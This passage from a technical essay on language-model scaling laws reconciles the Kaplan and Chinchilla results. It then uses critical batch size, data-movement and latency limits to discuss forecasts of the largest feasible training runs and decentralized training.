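| 2020 frontier | 1.1 trillion | 0.13 trillion | 0.12 | 2.03 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 85 billion | 1.7 trillion | 20 | 1.96 |

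The 2020 allocation assumes a batch size far below the critical batch size. Training the same model to the same loss at the critical batch size would take 0.26 trillion tokens and 20,000 PF-days.

The predicted losses come from the corrected Chinchilla formula. The formula puts the lowest possible loss at 1.82, so the gap of 0.07 nats is nearly a third of the remaining possible improvement. A model with 20 tokens per parameter could reach a loss of 2.03 with about an eighth of the compute. The formula favours the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule because both were derived from the same data. But it may understate the penalty for training on so little text. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were much higher than those of other runs with similar compute.

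### Where the gap came from

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 runs lowered the learning rate gradually over about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended there, so short runs looked worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best allocation.

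Porian and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the 2020 experiment and changing one thing at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. These are the exponents for model size on the larger one, RefinedWeb:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
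| Also matching the decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and β2, with no decay | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal vector into a score for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. In the reproduction, it accounts for roughly 10% of the compute for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest, so leaving it out made small models appear to use far less compute than they did.

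Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan et al.'s 2020 experiments, it lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. The smallest models should have finished training before then, but they had to use more data than was efficient to complete the warmup. This made the best amount of data look almost constant as compute grew. Porian et al. shortened the warmup to one token per parameter.

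Matching the decay to the length of the run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.497 with no decay. So Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation accounts for very little of the gap. Decay lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but it barely changes which model size is best.

In the final row, small models were trained with small batches, an adjustment that the 2020 batch correction made by calculation. When Porian and colleagues restored the old layer count and long warmup in the tuned setup, the exponent was 0.717, very close to the corrected 0.73. This is good evidence that the 2020 correction worked, whatever the faults in the formula behind it. Tuning lowers the exponent by about 0.12 with the old layer count and warmup and by about 0.10 without them, roughly a third of the total gap either way. Some of that reduction comes from tuning the learning rate and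 β2 rather than the batch size. The batch correction moved the 2020 result towards Chinchilla's, and the layer count and warmup account for most of the remaining gap.

Porian and colleagues tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour the Chinchilla result. But they estimate that ideal tuning at every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute nearly all of the discrepancy to counting only non-embedding parameters, N. Embedding parameters grow only as about the cube root of N. In a very small model, where embeddings dominate, the total is therefore roughly proportional to N^(1/3), so the model-size term in the Chinchilla formula falls as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). The exponent for N becomes β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76, even though the models are the same. When they simulated training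 curves from the Chinchilla formula over the 2020 range of model sizes, counting only non-embedding parameters, they got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. Five real models with under 5 million parameters gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

Pearce and Song's simulation contains no batch-size error, so its result should match the corrected 0.73 rather than the original 0.88, and it does. In both accounts the parameter count was the largest single error, but they differ over the warmup, which Pearce and Song did not examine. Porian and colleagues' breakdown of the errors is more convincing because their experiments used about as much compute as the original ones, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's.

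Pearce and Song also explain why Kaplan et al. and Chinchilla disagree about how quickly loss falls with compute. In the uncorrected 2020 fit, loss falls as C^−0.057. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss above the entropy of text falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, depending on the constants. Fitting a plain power law to the simulated small models gives about C^−0.07. Most of the apparent threefold difference comes from the use of small models, the way parameters are counted, and whether the formula subtracts the entropy.

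### Later checks and joint laws

The Chinchilla exponents have held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the published model sizes differ from those implied by the published architectures by up to 15%. They refitted the data with three versions of the parameter counts, and each gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best tokens-per-parameter ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio vary with compute, much as including or excluding embeddings does. These checks all reuse the original training runs, so they test only the analysis.

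Independent runs give somewhat more varied results. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2, which resembles the 2020 training data. DeepSeek had reported 0.578 on the same collection, but Porian and colleagues suspect that its runs repeated some of the text. The exponent is less certain for very large budgets, because Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size grow more slowly towards the top of their range. An exponent near 0.5 is well supported, but the rule of 20 tokens per parameter applies to one kind of model and data.

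Some newer work puts batch size back into the loss formula. Schaipp's law does this for a fixed batch, though its estimates of the best model size are unreliable. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, let the batch change during the run. They start from a result for convex problems, in which the loss surface has a single valley, and find that it also describes the loss curves of real language models after an early phase. In their formula, gradient noise at step t of a run of T steps adds to the final loss in proportion to

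η_t²/(B_t·∫_t^T η_s ds),

where η_t is the learning rate and B_t the batch size. Noise late in the run does more harm at a given learning rate, because later steps have less opportunity to correct it. Minimizing the total for a fixed number of tokens gives

B_t ∝ η_t/√(∫_t^T η_s ds).

If the learning rate stays constant for 90% of the steps and then falls linearly to zero, the batch should start at about half its average size, grow to 2.3 times the average, and stay there during the decay. If the learning rate falls linearly throughout, the best batch size is constant.

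In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, these schedules improved compute efficiency by 15% for Llama-style models and 6% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Li and colleagues caution that the advantage may disappear when training uses only low-precision arithmetic. They also treat the critical batch size as constant during training, although direct measurements show it rising for much of a run.

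Their law sets the batch schedule for a given model and amount of data, so it does not change the Chinchilla allocation. It can also save much less compute, at most 15% in these tests, compared with the roughly eightfold saving from correcting the allocation at 10,000 PF-days.

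## What compute forecasts take from the relation

Forecasters can use the critical batch size in two ways. They can predict the loss a model will reach with a given compute budget, using the trend in the corrected compute figures from 2020. They can also predict how quickly a developer can use that budget, because the critical batch size limits how many chips can usefully share one training step.

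### The loss that a budget buys

Kaplan and colleagues summarized their corrected runs in one line,

L = (3.1 × 10^8/C_min)^0.050,

with C_min in PF-days. They fitted the uncorrected runs too, with an exponent of 0.057 and a constant of 1.6 × 10^7, but recommended the corrected trend for predictions. The choice matters over a long extrapolation. At 10,000 PF-days the uncorrected trend predicts a loss of 1.52 and the corrected one 1.68. The uncorrected trend already reaches 1.68 at about 1,800 PF-days, so the batch correction makes that loss more than five times as expensive.

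The corrected trend can't continue indefinitely, and Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction in their own results that shows roughly where it must stop. They had a separate law for large models trained on a limited dataset and stopped before they overfit:

L = (5.4 × 10^13/D)^0.095.

On the 2020 compute-efficient frontier, training data grows only as C^0.26, where C is compute. The data law therefore limits the fall in loss to about C^−0.025, half the exponent of the compute law. Beyond some compute budget, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these values could be off by an order of magnitude either way.

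The uncertainty is easy to reproduce, because the paper gives the data needed at 1 PF-day as 4 × 10^10 tokens in one place and 2 × 10^10 in another. With the published exponents, the smaller figure puts the crossing near 10^4 PF-days and the larger one near 10^5. Training with very small batches would halve the smaller figure and move the crossing below 1,000 PF-days.

Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that at the crossing, models might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make the loss there a rough estimate of the entropy of language. The Chinchilla allocation removes most of the reason to believe this. If data grows as C^0.5, the data law falls as C^−0.0475, almost parallel to the compute law. The two lines then cross at around 10^37 PF-days, where both predict an impossible loss close to zero. So the contradiction came mainly from how little data the 2020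 frontier called for. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, implies that xAI's Grok 4 has since used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or nearly 6 million PF-days. That is about 600 times the compute at the crossing Kaplan and colleagues predicted.

Even a correct loss forecast would reveal little about what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues noted that smooth improvement in the loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. They also suggested that a small fall in loss might bring a large gain in ability when the loss is near the entropy of text. The constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, so a predicted loss of 1.68 applies only to models that share both. The formula also omits algorithmic progress, which lets later developers reach the same loss with less compute.

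### How the number of steps grows

On the 2020 frontier, the number of training steps barely grew with compute, so developers could train with more compute without taking much longer by running nearly all the extra work on chips in parallel.

If data grows as C^0.5 and the critical batch size as D^0.5, as the later results suggest, the number of steps, D/B, instead grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times more compute means ten times as many steps. The table gives the number of steps for runs at the critical batch size, calculated from the published fits. The second row combines 20 tokens per parameter with the formula of Bergsma and colleagues, which has an exponent slightly below 0.5.

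| Fits used | Steps at 1 PF-day | Steps at 10,000 PF-days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 frontier | 11,000 | 14,000 | 1.3 times |
| 20 tokens per parameter, Bergsma's formula | 4,600 | 54,000 | 12 times |

No published experiment measured this growth directly, and the second row extrapolates well beyond the runs behind it.

The minimum time per step also rises, because larger models usually have more layers and each layer needs the output of the one before. In the Chinchilla study's models, the number of layers grew as about N^0.27. Combined with the C^0.25 rule, this means that 10,000 times as much compute takes about 35 times as many sequential operations. The 2020 frontier with the same depth rule gives about 8 times as many.

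### From batch size to the largest possible run

Today's runs are far from the limit this sets. To find that limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modeled how thousands of chips divide up a training step.

Chips can split the work along the batch, along the width of the model's weight matrices, or by layer. Each chip's share has to be large enough that the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it needs matrices roughly 900 entries on a side to stay busy. Splitting by layer also requires dividing the batch, because most of the chips sit idle unless several pieces of the batch are in progress at once.

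The number of chips that can work efficiently is therefore proportional to bN/ℓ, where b is the batch size and ℓ the number of layers. Over a training time t, those chips supply compute in proportion to t·bN/ℓ. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs compute in proportion to N². Setting the two equal gives N ∝ t·b/ℓ, so the largest efficient run is

C_max ∝ (t·b/ℓ)².

Doubling the usable batch size quadruples the largest run that a developer can finish efficiently in a given time.

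Latency, the minimum delay in each operation, sets a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same work, simplifies the calculation. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication between chips. A step through 120 layers therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run can fit at most about 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can be trained in that time, even with more chips, has about 400 trillion parameters and takes around 2 × 10^31 operations to train.

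### How fast can the batch grow?

The forecast now depends on b. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argued from information theory, rather than from Kaplan's power law, that the noise scale should vary inversely with the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the entropy of text. The reducible loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution, and closer distributions take more samples to tell apart. To be useful for improving the model, a batch must at least be large enough to distinguish the model's predictions from the true distribution.

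The noise-scale formula gives a similar result in the simple case of a loss surface that curves equally in every direction. The squared gradient is then proportional to the height above the minimum, so tr(Σ)/|G|² is inversely proportional to that height. But this minimum is the lowest loss the given model can reach, which is above the entropy of text. The difference hardly matters for models on the Chinchilla frontier, because both parts of the reducible loss shrink at about the same rate.

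The reducible loss on that frontier falls roughly as C^(−1/6), so the predicted critical batch size grows as C^(1/6), which is D^(1/3). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph started from a critical batch size of about 4 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 operations and simulated three-month runs on H100s. Dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, reached 2 × 10^28 operations before the chips fell below 80% of the utilization that a single chip can sustain. At 2024 growth rates, the largest runs would reach that scale in about three years.

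Other assumptions about the batch move this point enormously:

| Growth of the batch size | Utilization falls near |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 million tokens | 2 × 10^27 operations |
| C^(1/6), the baseline | 2 × 10^28 |
| D^0.47, from Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 10^30 |
| C^0.33, from DeepSeek | 3 × 10^33 |

The first row is a calculation from their simplified formula, assuming models keep getting deeper as they grow. The other rows come from the full simulation, including one from a run Epoch AI did after Zhang and colleagues published their fit.

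The DeepSeek row is the least credible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call it rather optimistic, because many of the models it is based on trained on more data than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. It also describes the optimal batch size rather than the critical one, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

The D^0.47 row has the best experimental support and is, if anything, cautious. Zhang and colleagues' threshold is only a fifth of B_crit, so a developer willing to use more data could use larger batches. The baseline looks too low. It allows a batch of about 27 million tokens for a dense run of 2 × 10^28 operations, while Bergsma's formula gives about 320 million. DeepSeek-V3 already used batches of up to 63 million tokens in a far smaller run, though it is a mixture-of-experts model, for which the baseline allows larger batches.

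But that extrapolates to more than 2,000 times as much data as Bergsma's largest run used. If the critical batch size levelled off at 17 million tokens, as the direct measurements on OLMo might suggest, the simplified formula would again put the fall in utilization at about 2 × 10^28. Such a plateau would affect the forecast more than the choice between exponents of 0.46 and 0.5.

The optimizer could matter just as much. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes training with weights held at a fixed overall size. In one test, the team trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens at four batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, tuning the learning rate for each. The best losses differed by at most 0.004. Bergsma's formula gives a critical batch size of about 4 million tokens for this much data, and by the trade-off curve and the Chinchilla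 formula, the largest batch should have raised the loss by about 0.06 nats. This setup seems to allow much larger batches than the older fits predict. The result comes from a single configuration, and the team left the dependence on the amount of data for later work, so forecasters can't yet draw a new law from it.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* used these limits to forecast the largest training run that power, chip production, data and latency would each allow by the end of the decade. With a fixed batch of 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, latency capped runs at between 2 × 10^30 and 2 × 10^32 operations. With the batch growing as the cube root of model size, the range was 3 × 10^30 to 10^32. Power and chip production were the tightest limits, and the overall estimate for the largest possible run was about 2 × 10^29 operations.

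The critical batch size had little influence on the headline figure, partly because the forecast left out the tighter of the two limits from the earlier model. Epoch AI said in a note that it had not covered slowdowns from moving data within chips, although it expected them to limit training before latency did. With the baseline batch rule and a three-month run, utilization starts to fall at 2 × 10^28 operations, a tenth of the forecast. This limit grows with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run, the longest that the forecast considers, raises it to about 1.8 × 10^29, close to the forecast. The measured batch laws raise it further.

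Epoch AI's later article on decentralized training relies on the batch relation much more directly. It describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fibre ring. The sites have to exchange gradients after every step, so the plan works only if steps are long. Epoch AI extrapolated Bergsma's formula to 2,000 trillion tokens and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, a 100-day run would have 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Exchanging gradients takes about 0.22 seconds per step, so it adds less than 5% to the training time even if communication and computation don't overlap.

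The extrapolation covers a factor of about 20,000 in data. Bergsma's formula takes the minimum data as its input, but a run at the critical batch size needs twice that, which the calculation leaves out. A run of 2,000 trillion tokens at this batch size would reach only about the loss that small batches could reach with 1,000 trillion.

A few months later, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumed that batch size grows as D^0.3, much more slowly than the square root in the earlier article. DeepSeek-V3 used a batch of 63 million tokens for 14.8 trillion tokens of data, and scaling from there gives a batch of about 275 million tokens for the 10-gigawatt run. Each step would then last 1.2 seconds. The plan would still be feasible, but the time spent exchanging gradients would no longer be negligible and could add nearly a fifth to the training time.

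Developers can also avoid exchanging gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo tolerates significantly larger batches than ordinary training. But it uses compute less efficiently. By Epoch AI's reading of the published results, going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and 10,000 copies might need six times as much compute as a centralized run. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) extends the approach to distant data centers because keeping thousands of chips in near-perfect synchronization is getting harder. A limit calculated for ordinary synchronous training may therefore not constrain developers who can accept lower efficiency.

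Other delays have nothing to do with batch size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. That estimate applies to a company's total stock of chips, so individual training runs could grow faster than the stock for a while by using a larger share of it.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

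All these limits are for a training run that uses its whole compute budget to predict text. Epoch AI treats its 10-gigawatt example as a worst case for this reason, and expects much of the compute in a real run of that size to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many attempts at a task, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts don't depend on each other, so they can run on separate machines with little communication. When the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the parameters.

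The critical batch size still limits the updates, but its value can't be calculated from the formulas fitted to text prediction. In the 2018 experiments it varied far more across tasks than it does among language models, and the largest values came from training an agent to play a game by reinforcement learning.

Inference, the running of finished models, also competes for chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. Heavy use gives developers a reason to train smaller models on more data, because smaller models cost less to run. The 10-gigawatt example assumes 500 tokens for each parameter in use. At the same compute, the model is a fifth of the size it would be with 20 tokens per parameter, and it trains on five times as much data. If the critical batch size grows as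 the square root of the data, such a run needs about 2.2 times as many steps, and the smaller model also leaves less work to divide among chips within each step.
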